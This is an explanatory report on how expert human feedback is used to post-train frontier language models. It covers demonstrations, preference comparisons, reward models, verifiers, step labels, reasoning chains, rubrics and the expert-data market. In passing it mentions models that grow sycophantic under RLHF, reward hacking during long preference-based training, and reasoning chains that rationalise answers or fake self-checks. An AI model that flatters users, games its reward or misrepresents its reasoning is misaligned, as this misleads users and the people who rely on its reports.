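# Expert human feedback in the training of frontier AI models: quality, diversity and bias

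## What do human experts contribute when a frontier model is trained?

Frontier AI models are the most capable language models of their day, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them in two phases. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Everything after that is post-training, which aims to make the model useful, capable and well behaved. Human experts, such as doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians, contribute mainly to post-training. They write and solve problems, compare the model's answers, and write criteria for scoring new ones.

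Experts' work matters because post-training depends heavily on its data. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 150 public studies and system reports, and cites recent findings that the quality and construction of the data often affect performance more than the choice of training algorithm. The leading developers publish few details about how they use experts. Much of what outsiders know comes from interviews, from reports on openly released models, and from firms that sell expert data and so benefit when it is considered important.

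### Copying examples

The simplest way to use an expert is to train the model to imitate one. In supervised fine-tuning, the expert writes a demonstration, which is a good answer to a prompt, and training raises the probability that the model will produce that answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A demonstration for a proof or a diagnosis usually includes a reasoning chain, the written steps from the problem to its answer, because the answer alone would be little help with the next problem.

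This kind of training does not separate what makes a demonstration correct from its writer's habits. Li and colleagues observe that worked solutions can pass on answers along with ways of breaking up problems, expressing doubt, formatting, and deciding when to stop.

Developers still use fine-tuning partly because it is simple to set up. In early 2026 Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at frontier developers, smaller labs and startups that build training tasks. One of them said that fine-tuning needs only a single good example, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts, some more successful than others, and a reliable way to grade them. A startup founder said that developers who trail the leaders tend to be more interested in fine-tuning.

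### Learning from comparisons

Writing a first-rate answer takes time, and people can often recognise one they could not easily have written. Developers therefore also show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Each choice carries little information, but many together are enough to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and expresses the prediction as a number called the reward.

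The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when the gap is 2, and it approaches 100% as the gap widens further. Training works in the opposite direction, estimating the gap from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores A about one point above B.

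*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of why trained models agree too readily with their users, stresses that a reward learned from comparisons reflects the preferences of the people who made them. The reward tracks accuracy only as far as their preferences do.

Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters. Researchers call the model that is still in training the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy produces answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An expert who compared a few hundred pairs can therefore influence the scores of a great many answers that no person ever reads.

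Developers limit how far the policy may move, since a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike the ones in its training data. The standard objective, in the form that Shapira and colleagues use, is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy and π₀ is the policy at the start. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are: it is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the policy now gives, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The remaining symbol, β, is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes movement cheaper, so training pushes the policy harder towards reward. (Many papers attach the letter β to the penalty itself, and there a large β means little movement.)

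For any one prompt, the best policy under this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a model starts out giving a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90%, with rewards of 1 and 0. The good answer's share rises to 23% with β = 1, 69% with β = 3 and 94% with β = 5.

The penalty keeps these shares below 100%. At β = 3, the policy that gives the good answer 69% of the time receives 0.69 in reward and loses 0.33 to the penalty, for a net of 0.36. A policy that always gave the good answer would receive 1 and lose 0.77, for a net of 0.23. If raters had preferred the poor answer, training would have promoted it by the same rule.

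OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, established the sequence of demonstrations, reward model and RL in 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) covers the variations since then. Meta, for instance, used the reward model only as a filter when training Llama 3 in 2024. In each of six rounds, Llama 3 produced several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and these became new examples for Llama 3 to copy.

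### Training against verifiers and rubrics

A reward model predicts how people would judge an answer. When a program can check the answer, a developer can train without a reward model. OpenAI began the current wave of such training with o1, using mathematics and coding problems. The team behind the open model Tülu 3 coined the name "RL with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. According to Lambert and Timbers, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the method central to its R1 model two months later.

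A verifier is anything that marks an answer right or wrong during RL, and experts contribute different things for different kinds of verifier. Li and colleagues begin with tasks that a program can check. For these tasks, the expert supplies a problem with its answer key, or a programming task with tests that working code must pass.

Other tasks need an environment, a simulated workplace in which the model can act. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. Engineers build the software, but one founder said that writing good tasks for it depends more on knowledge of the field and skill at prompting than on training in machine learning.

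No program can settle whether a legal memo or advice to a patient is good. For tasks like these, an expert may write a rubric, a list of criteria for that one task. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) then checks each criterion and combines the results into a score.

The part of a model's work that experts grade also varies. It may be the final answer, each step of the reasoning, a single action in an environment, or a whole episode. Finding the first false line in a proof gives more information than marking the conclusion wrong, but it takes a mathematician longer.

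However the scores arise, training has to turn them into a direction. A score of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves and a great deal on one that it almost never solves. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), deals with this by having the policy answer the same prompt several times and comparing the attempts. The group-relative advantage of attempt i is

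Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. Rarer successes have larger advantages, and a lone success among 64 attempts has an advantage of 7.9.

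This formula shapes what developers ask experts to write. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One might drop a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts. A task that the model never solves could be very hard, or impossible because its author made a mistake. A second expert can tell the two apart by solving it without seeing the answer. Experts therefore have to write tasks that the current model can solve only some of the time, and the difficulty required changes with every model.

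Since the start of 2026, the training sequence has become more elaborate. Lambert and Timbers describe developers who train separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and RL, and then merge them. To merge them, developers have a general model generate its own answers and train it, token by token, towards what the relevant specialist would have written. Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 had about six specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. Other recent models, including Kimi K2.5, were trained without this merging step. Where developers use it, an error in the medical tasks would presumably reach the general model through the medical specialist.

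### Quality, diversity and bias

Expert data can go wrong in three ways, which a single medical question can illustrate. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a sound answer advises against ibuprofen and suggests something that is usually safer, such as paracetamol.

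Quality is the degree to which a piece of expert work is correct and measures what it is supposed to measure. In this example, the work is low quality if the answer key marks "yes, at normal doses" as correct. It is also low quality, though less visibly, if a demonstration reaches the right advice for a wrong reason, such as that ibuprofen cancels out warfarin. A verifier that checks only the final advice would pass that answer.

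Diversity is the range of tasks in the data, of ways to solve them, and of people whose judgement went into them. A dataset could contain a thousand flawlessly answered questions about drug interactions in which every patient names both drugs and has no other illness. A model trained on it would get no practice with a patient who forgets to mention warfarin, where the right response is to ask what else they take. Checking the items one at a time would not reveal this gap, because each is sound on its own.

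Bias is a consistent lean in raters' judgements towards something other than what they were asked to judge. For example, raters asked to choose the medically sounder of two replies may tend to pick the one that agrees with the patient. A developer can average out random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, by collecting more judgements. But if the raters share a bias, collecting more of their judgements only increases the reward model's confidence in the biased preference.

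### From crowd workers to paid professionals

For years, researchers and companies could buy human judgements on general marketplaces, where almost anyone could sign up to do small tasks. The best known, Mechanical Turk, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser, who described years of falling investment before the closure, while many workers left for rival platforms.

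General crowd workers still contribute, but the most valuable judgements now require expertise they lack. Most people can say whether a photograph shows a cat or whether a reply is polite, but models now draft contracts, and few people can say whether a clause would hold up in court.

Firms that recruit professionals have grown quickly as a result, and Mercor, founded in 2023, is among the best documented. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), two of its staff, describe a two-sided marketplace in which Mercor bills AI developers and other clients and pays independent contractors for the work. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, put its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. The Information also reported that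 the figure had been $10 million two years earlier.

Gross revenue makes a business of this kind look larger than it is, since most of the money passes through to contractors. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, reports that contractors receive about two-thirds. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Two-thirds of the $614 million in first-half revenue is roughly $2.3 million a day, consistent with the "over $2 million" a day that Brazeal and Shimozawa reported in May. By November, Mercor's website listed daily payouts of more than $4 million.

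According to the same sources, more than 30,000 contractors were active in a given week in May. Mercor lists an average contracted rate of $90 an hour. At that rate, the May payouts would cover about five hours of work a week per active contractor, so for most of them this is probably a sideline. Some fields pay far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the chief executive's announcement of a funding round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, refers to a network of more than five million experts. That figure overstates the active workforce, which would be little more than 1% of the network even if it had doubled since May, as payouts did.

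Other companies do similar work to Mercor's. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates, and its annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion by the spring of 2026, according to The Information. Specialised startups build environments, software companies collaborate on tasks for their own products, and AI developers have been doing more of the work themselves.

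Makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the company's top customers. A few developers can therefore largely decide what kinds of expertise the market pays for. Mercor is trying to widen its customer base. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients.

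Expert data still cost less than the computing power developers use to train on them. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that an RL task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize, which builds such tasks and so has reason to defend their price, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each one. If that is roughly right, a developer who saves a few hundred dollars by buying a carelessly made task risks wasting several times as much on training with it.

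## How are expert-written reasoning chains collected, and do they still help?

Experts take longer to produce a reasoning chain than an answer key because they have to write down every step as well as the result. Developers collect chains, or judgements about chains, in four main forms, which differ mostly in how much of the text a model has written before the expert starts.

### What the expert sees, writes and submits

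Writing a full solution from scratch is the most demanding form. The expert sees only the problem and submits everything from the first reading to the final answer. Polished solutions usually leave out false starts and checks, so Simonds, Lau and Bandi (2024), in *REL*, had the solver talk aloud while working on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Software transcribed the speech, and the transcript was cleaned up by hand. A language model then expanded it with more brainstorming and checking, and a human editor reworked the result because the model's added reflections tended to be superficial. In one recording, about a frog jumping between lily pads, the solver misreads the question, notices the mistake, and then wonders whether there is an easier method than the obvious one.

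Experts who write hard questions can attach a rationale, a short argument for the answer. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be difficult for frontier models, submitted one with each question and answer. Because the writer already knows the answer, a rationale normally justifies it without showing how someone might have found it. That is enough for a reviewer to check the answer key, but it is of limited use as a demonstration of how to solve the problem.

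For step labels, the expert sees a problem and a model's solution, divided into steps, and marks each step, possibly without writing anything. Instructions vary. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) also saw a standard solution, and looked for the first step that was incorrect or that made the right answer unreachable unless revised. Every earlier step then counted as correct and every later one as incorrect.

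Finally, the expert can correct a chain that a model has written. DeepSeek did this to prepare its R1 model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Annotators took reasoning from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and rewrote it in a more natural, conversational style. To extend this fairly small amount of human editing to thousands of chains, DeepSeek gave the rewritten chains to a language model as examples, had it convert the rest, and had people check the output.

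### PRM800K and the labelling of steps

The best-documented collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for competition mathematics problems. The researchers showed labellers the problem, its correct final answer and the model's steps, but withheld reference solutions so that labellers would not favour one route to the answer. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise.

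Collection was slow in the first phase, when labellers rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many solutions turned into a series of reasonable remarks that made no progress, and this phase produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

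The second phase ran for ten rounds. In each round, OpenAI trained a reward model on the labels collected so far and used it to choose which solutions people would label next, mostly ones that scored highly but ended in a wrong answer. The wrong answer meant that the solution contained at least one mistake the reward model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

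OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete, it had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only 14% of the solutions reached the right answer, because of how OpenAI chose them, but 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

To join the second phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. OpenAI kept mixing in test questions afterwards and removed labellers whose quality dropped too far.

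The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.98 for every step scores 0.82, but if one of those steps has a probability of 0.30 instead, the score falls to 0.25. The highest-scoring of many candidate solutions was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

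That comparison is imperfect because the two reward models had different training sets, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of reward model. The labels in that experiment came from the large reward model, not from people. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions and did not test what happens when a policy trains against one.

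Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid paying for human step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces the move from human labels to automatic ones, and then to step checkers trained with formal proof tools. These substitutes also produce errors. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of a system that searches for information before answering. The research team checked 50 records and agreed with 84% of the labels. A frontier model also audited the labels. It agreed strongly with those on final answers, but little more than chance with those on intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added anything useful.

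A proof checker avoids that kind of subjectivity, but it can reject sound mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to label steps written in ordinary prose. One step correctly relied on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it failed because the Lean translation named the library result in a form that the installed version did not accept.

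The definition of a bad step also varies between datasets. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common test for step checkers, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A true but unexplained claim can therefore be labeled an error in one dataset and correct in the other, so a developer who merges the two would train on contradictory labels.

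### The case for letting RL find the chains

Researchers had doubts about paying people to write reasoning well before this automation. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) lists the main ones: human annotation is expensive, it offers no clear path to problems harder than the annotators can solve, and the text is unlike what the model would write itself.

OpenAI's o1 made the alternative prominent later that year. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* credits RL with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones, and change approach when one is not working. OpenAI also calls the training "highly data-efficient" in a passage quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Neither statement compares RL with training on chains that people wrote.

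DeepSeek's researchers say that human-written reasoning chains are hard to collect at scale, introduce cognitive biases, and limit a model to the methods of the people who wrote them. They add that people's solutions often omit the reflection and verification that a model would need to learn.

To test the alternative, they trained R1-Zero with RL and no fine-tuning. The model produced 16 answers to each question and received reward only for a correct final answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains also grew much longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches that nobody had shown it. The researchers concluded that the key ingredients are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

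R1-Zero had some exposure to reasoning before RL, though, because its pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code and, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a cleaner test, a later model pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text, from which the developers tried to remove AI-generated content. Its RL began "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces", and the finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. The developers avoided copying other companies' models because they believe that imitation is a quicker way to gain abilities, but that those abilities lack the steerability and robustness a long RL run requires.

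That model still learned human reasoning from books, papers and code, and from a training phase before RL that emphasised science and mathematics. But the result is good evidence that a developer doesn't need reasoning chains written specifically for training, at least where a program can check the answers. It doesn't show whether starting with a good set of chains would have made the training cheaper.

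### What written chains still do

The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, before starting RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of chains that people had cleaned up.

At that point the new model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small size of the starting set. R1-Zero had also completed its whole RL run, while the new model had only copied examples, so the gap doesn't show that the edited chains did harm. Copying alone had raised the score from the base model's 15.6%, most of the way to R1-Zero's. It also helped with following instructions, where the new model scored 71.7% on a standard test, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

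By the end of its training, R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, with 79.8%, but it was still behind on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% against 88.1%. Making the chains readable may therefore have reduced the model's reasoning ability somewhat. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance. The company says it used the edited chains mainly for product reasons, and admits that a chatty first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

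Small curated datasets such as s1K and LIMO have produced strong reasoning from few demonstrations. Li and colleagues conclude that this works only when the base model already has the skill and the examples bring it out. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes s1K and several similar sets as machine-generated, so these results support using good examples but don't support hiring experts to write them.

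*NaturalThoughts* (2025) argues that chains from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning for RL to explore, whereas RL alone mostly works with the reasoning a model already has. If that is right, most developers should train on chains from the best model they can get. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so this is one case where experts could still help.

Human-written examples are also useful in fields without checkable answers. For tasks such as writing, where DeepSeek had no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create examples and kept RL short. In R1's final stage, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

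Chains can also teach judgement that answers alone do not. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports on two small models trained to answer questions from conflicting evidence, or to refuse when they should. Both did this better when trained on chains than when trained only on answers. The share of their refusals that were warranted was about 19 percentage points higher for one model and 20 for the other. The chain-trained versions had 3–6% more training examples, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap.

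### Human and model authors compared

In most direct comparisons, reasoning chains generated by models work better as training data than chains written by people. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that just 20 chains from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, turned a base model of similar size into a reasoning model. Chains written by human annotators did not work as well, even after several rounds of editing and with guidance about structure.

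*Shape of Thought* (2025) compared training models on carefully verified human solutions with training them on two sets of model-written chains, one with right final answers and one with wrong ones. Models trained on either model-written set did better than those trained on the human solutions, even when every final answer in the set was wrong. Paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble a model's writing made them more effective as training data.

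This is probably because fine-tuning changes the model most where the training text is unfamiliar. Training raises the score behind each token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token, so a token with p = 0.3 gets seven times the push of one with p = 0.9. If an expert's phrasing is unfamiliar throughout, much of the training goes into changing how the model writes rather than how it reasons. A chain with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps in familiar language.

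Training a model on reasoning chains in an unfamiliar style can make it worse. *Weasel* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, reports that this sometimes happened when a reasoning model was fine-tuned on chains from another source. The remedy was to keep the expert's actions and have the model write its own reasoning for each one. This suggests that experts can usefully provide the decisions while the model writes the reasoning.

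The spoken solutions in *REL* are the main evidence on the other side. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 100 of them raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 6.66% to 18.89%, or from two problems out of 30 to nearly six. Fine-tuning on official solutions to the same kind of problem left the score at 4–6%, even with about a thousand of them. Recordings of the search for a solution clearly helped more than finished solutions did. But the human recordings all came from one annotator, the first author, and language models had expanded every chain. Simonds and colleagues say that prompting models without the human recordings did not work, but it is hard to know whether that would hold for the much stronger models available now.

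On balance, there is little reason to pay mathematicians to write reasoning chains for problems that a strong model can already solve. These comparisons are much weaker evidence about areas where no model yet reasons as well as the expert, because machine-written chains would be worse there too.

### Long chains and lucky answers

If models write most of the chains, experts spend more of their time judging them. Neither a chain's length nor a correct answer is a reliable sign of quality. Li and colleagues point out that even a long chain can leave out whatever determined the answer, or rationalise a choice the model made for some other reason. In *REL*, models prompted to reflect on their work often wrote what looked like self-examination but didn't check anything. DeepSeek itself reports that R1 writes too much on simple questions.

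Correct answers are a better guide, but an imperfect one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. For each of the 237 solutions, the researchers wanted to know whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two language models separately debated all 237. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

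Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound throughout, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step. Those 24 make up 16% of the solutions with right answers. Most of their errors were fairly harmless. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the answer.

Only two of the 24 had a real flaw in their reasoning. One question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is a different quantity from frequency.

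Experts can find such errors but do not always agree on where the errors are. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. Step labels are therefore much noisier than verdicts on the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues also asked eight language models to look for errors in solutions, with and without an answer described as known to be correct. Having the answer raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed, from 0.64 to 0.80. Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where a checker can compare the solution's answer with the one supplied. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, detection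 fell by 8 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance.

The researchers then falsely told seven of the checkers that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of these faulty solutions that the checkers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In many cases, they passed a solution in which they had previously found the exact mistake.

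This could easily happen by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. PRM800K's labellers could also see the final answer as they worked. The experiment tested models, not people, so it cannot show whether the labellers were swayed in the same way, but it is a reason to have experts judge the reasoning before they see the reference answer.

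### What cleaned-up records leave out

Tidying causes a different problem when the chain records an agent's actions in an environment. Li and colleagues observe that developers often keep a clean, successful transcript and delete the failed actions, retries and recoveries.

Suppose an agent has to make a table of monthly revenue. It writes a formula, gets an error, inspects the spreadsheet, finds that the dates are stored as text, converts them and tries again. The cleaned record contains only the date conversion and the working formula. A model trained on this record learns to convert dates but sees no example of discovering that they need converting, so when its own first formula fails, it faces a situation missing from its training data.

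Comparing failed attempts with successful ones also helps with credit assignment, which means working out which action caused the result. If two attempts share their first five actions and then diverge, and only one succeeds, the sixth action is the most likely cause.

Leaving every mistake in can harm the model. In preliminary experiments for *REL*, human slips in algebra made the trained model worse, and it began to get calculations wrong that it had previously got right. The researchers therefore removed computational errors but kept mistaken approaches, adding a passage in which the solver notices the problem and corrects it. A mistaken approach seems worth keeping when its correction is included. The second phase of PRM800K could not capture such corrections because labelling stopped at the first bad step.

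For agents, Li and colleagues recommend storing whole, replayable episodes with the state of the environment, each action and its result, the failures and retries, and the success criterion. An expert demonstrating the revenue task would then submit the original spreadsheet and the entire session, including the formula that failed.

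## How does an expert's judgement become a score the model is trained on?

RL needs a number for every answer the model produces, but experts don't usually judge in numbers. A doctor reading a reply about warfarin, for example, might notice that it recommends the wrong painkiller. Developers can record that observation in several forms, which differ in how much of the doctor's reasoning they preserve and in whether developers can apply them to answers the doctor has never read.

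### What each form of feedback records

Suppose a model gives two replies to the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen. Reply A advises against ibuprofen, explains that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and recommends naproxen instead. Recommending naproxen is a bad mistake, because it is in the same family of drugs as ibuprofen and carries the same kind of risk. Reply B advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but gives no reason.

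| Form | What the doctor submits | What training can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | B is better than A | B should score higher, for an unstated reason |
| Grade | 3 out of 10 for A, 7 out of 10 for B | Roughly how good each reply is |
| Critique | A note that naproxen also raises the risk of bleeding, and that B should explain its advice | Why B is better, if a model can interpret the note |
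| Edit | Reply A with "naproxen" changed to "paracetamol" | Which words were wrong and what should replace them |
| Rubric | A list of what any reply should include or avoid | How to score replies that the doctor has never seen |

The choice contains at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. A grade out of ten can contain up to 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), if doctors mean the same thing by a 7. Neither the choice nor the grade records anything about naproxen. Reply B is also shorter than reply A, so a reward model trained on the choice could learn to score short replies higher.

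The edit provides a new demonstration and a comparison, since the doctor presumably prefers the edited reply to the original. The two versions differ by one word, so length can't explain the preference. But the edit doesn't show why the doctor made it, and it would look the same if the doctor had objected to the price of naproxen.

A critique gives the reason for a judgement, but in ordinary language, which must then be converted into a reward. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing correctly. With two options, it can be right half the time by luck, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave.

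Their training set had 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with critiques by people. From these critiques, a helper model learned to list the key points that a good critique should cover, and it did the same for the remaining 48,000 comparisons. Another helper then checked the reward model's critiques against the list. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its score is

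2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model received this score as a bonus only if it had also chosen the right answer.

With one base model, the method achieved an average score of 70.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 for training on choices alone. When the researchers removed the bonus, the share of correct choices that were based on unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Training a policy against the method's reward model raised its score on a test of instruction following from 84.8% to 87.1%, whereas using the reward model trained only on choices lowered the score to 83.7%.

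The helper's list of key points is a small rubric for judging critiques. When an expert writes a rubric for a task, developers don't have to infer the criteria from comments on particular answers.

### How experts write a rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more detailed public accounts of the procedure. It comes from Surge AI, which sells expert-written data of this kind. Before writing any criteria, the experts read several model answers to a prompt and restate, in their own words, what the user wants and why.

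They do this because the literal wording of a request can be misleading. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asks how to get the last three characters of each filename because they want the file extensions. The criterion "returns the last three characters" would give full marks to code that turns photo.jpeg into "peg" and main.c into "n.c", and would fail code that correctly splits each name at its final dot. A policy trained on this criterion would learn to write the faulty code. A criterion that required the full extension, whatever its length, would reward the correct code.

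*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well judge models use rubrics, hid model answers from the rubric writers so that they would not tailor their criteria to those answers. That is sensible for a test, but for training it seems more useful to let writers see how models fail, since a doctor might not think to penalise naproxen until a model has recommended it.

Each criterion should be a single yes-or-no check. If one criterion requires a reply to both advise against ibuprofen and explain the risk of bleeding, a judge model can't give a good verdict on a reply that does only one. Mehta and colleagues also warn against splitting criteria too finely, and aim for the smallest unit that is still meaningful.

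For example, suppose a reply should recommend paracetamol at no more than 4 grams a day, the usual adult limit. An author could split this into three checks: the reply recommends paracetamol, it states a daily limit, and the limit is 4 grams. A reply that gave the limit as 40 grams would then pass two of the three.

Criteria should also contain the facts needed to check them. If a criterion is worded "gives 4 grams as the daily limit" instead of "states the correct daily limit", the judge model can check the response without having to recall the limit.

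The author then tests each criterion by grading a reference answer by hand and comparing the verdict with the judge model's. If the two differ, the criterion's wording may be ambiguous. One criterion at Surge required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge model counted the phrase "his heart" as alliteration. The author rewrote the criterion to define alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants, and the verdicts then matched.

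A judge's agreement with the author on one good answer is weak evidence that the judge works, because a judge that passes everything would also agree. The author therefore changes the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. For the criterion "advises against ibuprofen", the author could change "You should avoid ibuprofen" to "You don't need to avoid ibuprofen". If the judge still passes the reply, it is responding to the wording without registering that the advice has changed.

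### From verdicts to a score

The remaining step is to combine the verdicts. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a common formula:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties incurred) / total positive points available

A doctor might write this rubric for the warfarin question:

- Advises against ibuprofen: 10 points
- Explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding: 6 points
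- Suggests a usually safer painkiller, such as paracetamol: 4 points
- Recommends another drug of the same family as ibuprofen: −8 points

Reply A meets the first two criteria and incurs the penalty, so it scores (10 + 6 − 8) / 20 = 0.40. Reply B scores (10 + 4) / 20 = 0.70. This matches the doctor's ranking, but without the penalty reply A would score 0.80 and rank first.

The size of the penalty also affects which replies training favours. A reply that said only "don't take ibuprofen" would score 0.50. If the penalty were 4 points instead of 8, reply A would score 0.60, and training would favour its dangerous recommendation over the curt but safe reply.

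Even with a well-chosen penalty, GRPO only compares reply A with the other attempts in its group. If reply A scores 0.40 and the other three attempts score zero, reply A has an advantage of 1.73. A perfect reply in its place would have the same advantage, so training would reinforce reply A, including its naproxen recommendation, as strongly as it would a perfect reply.

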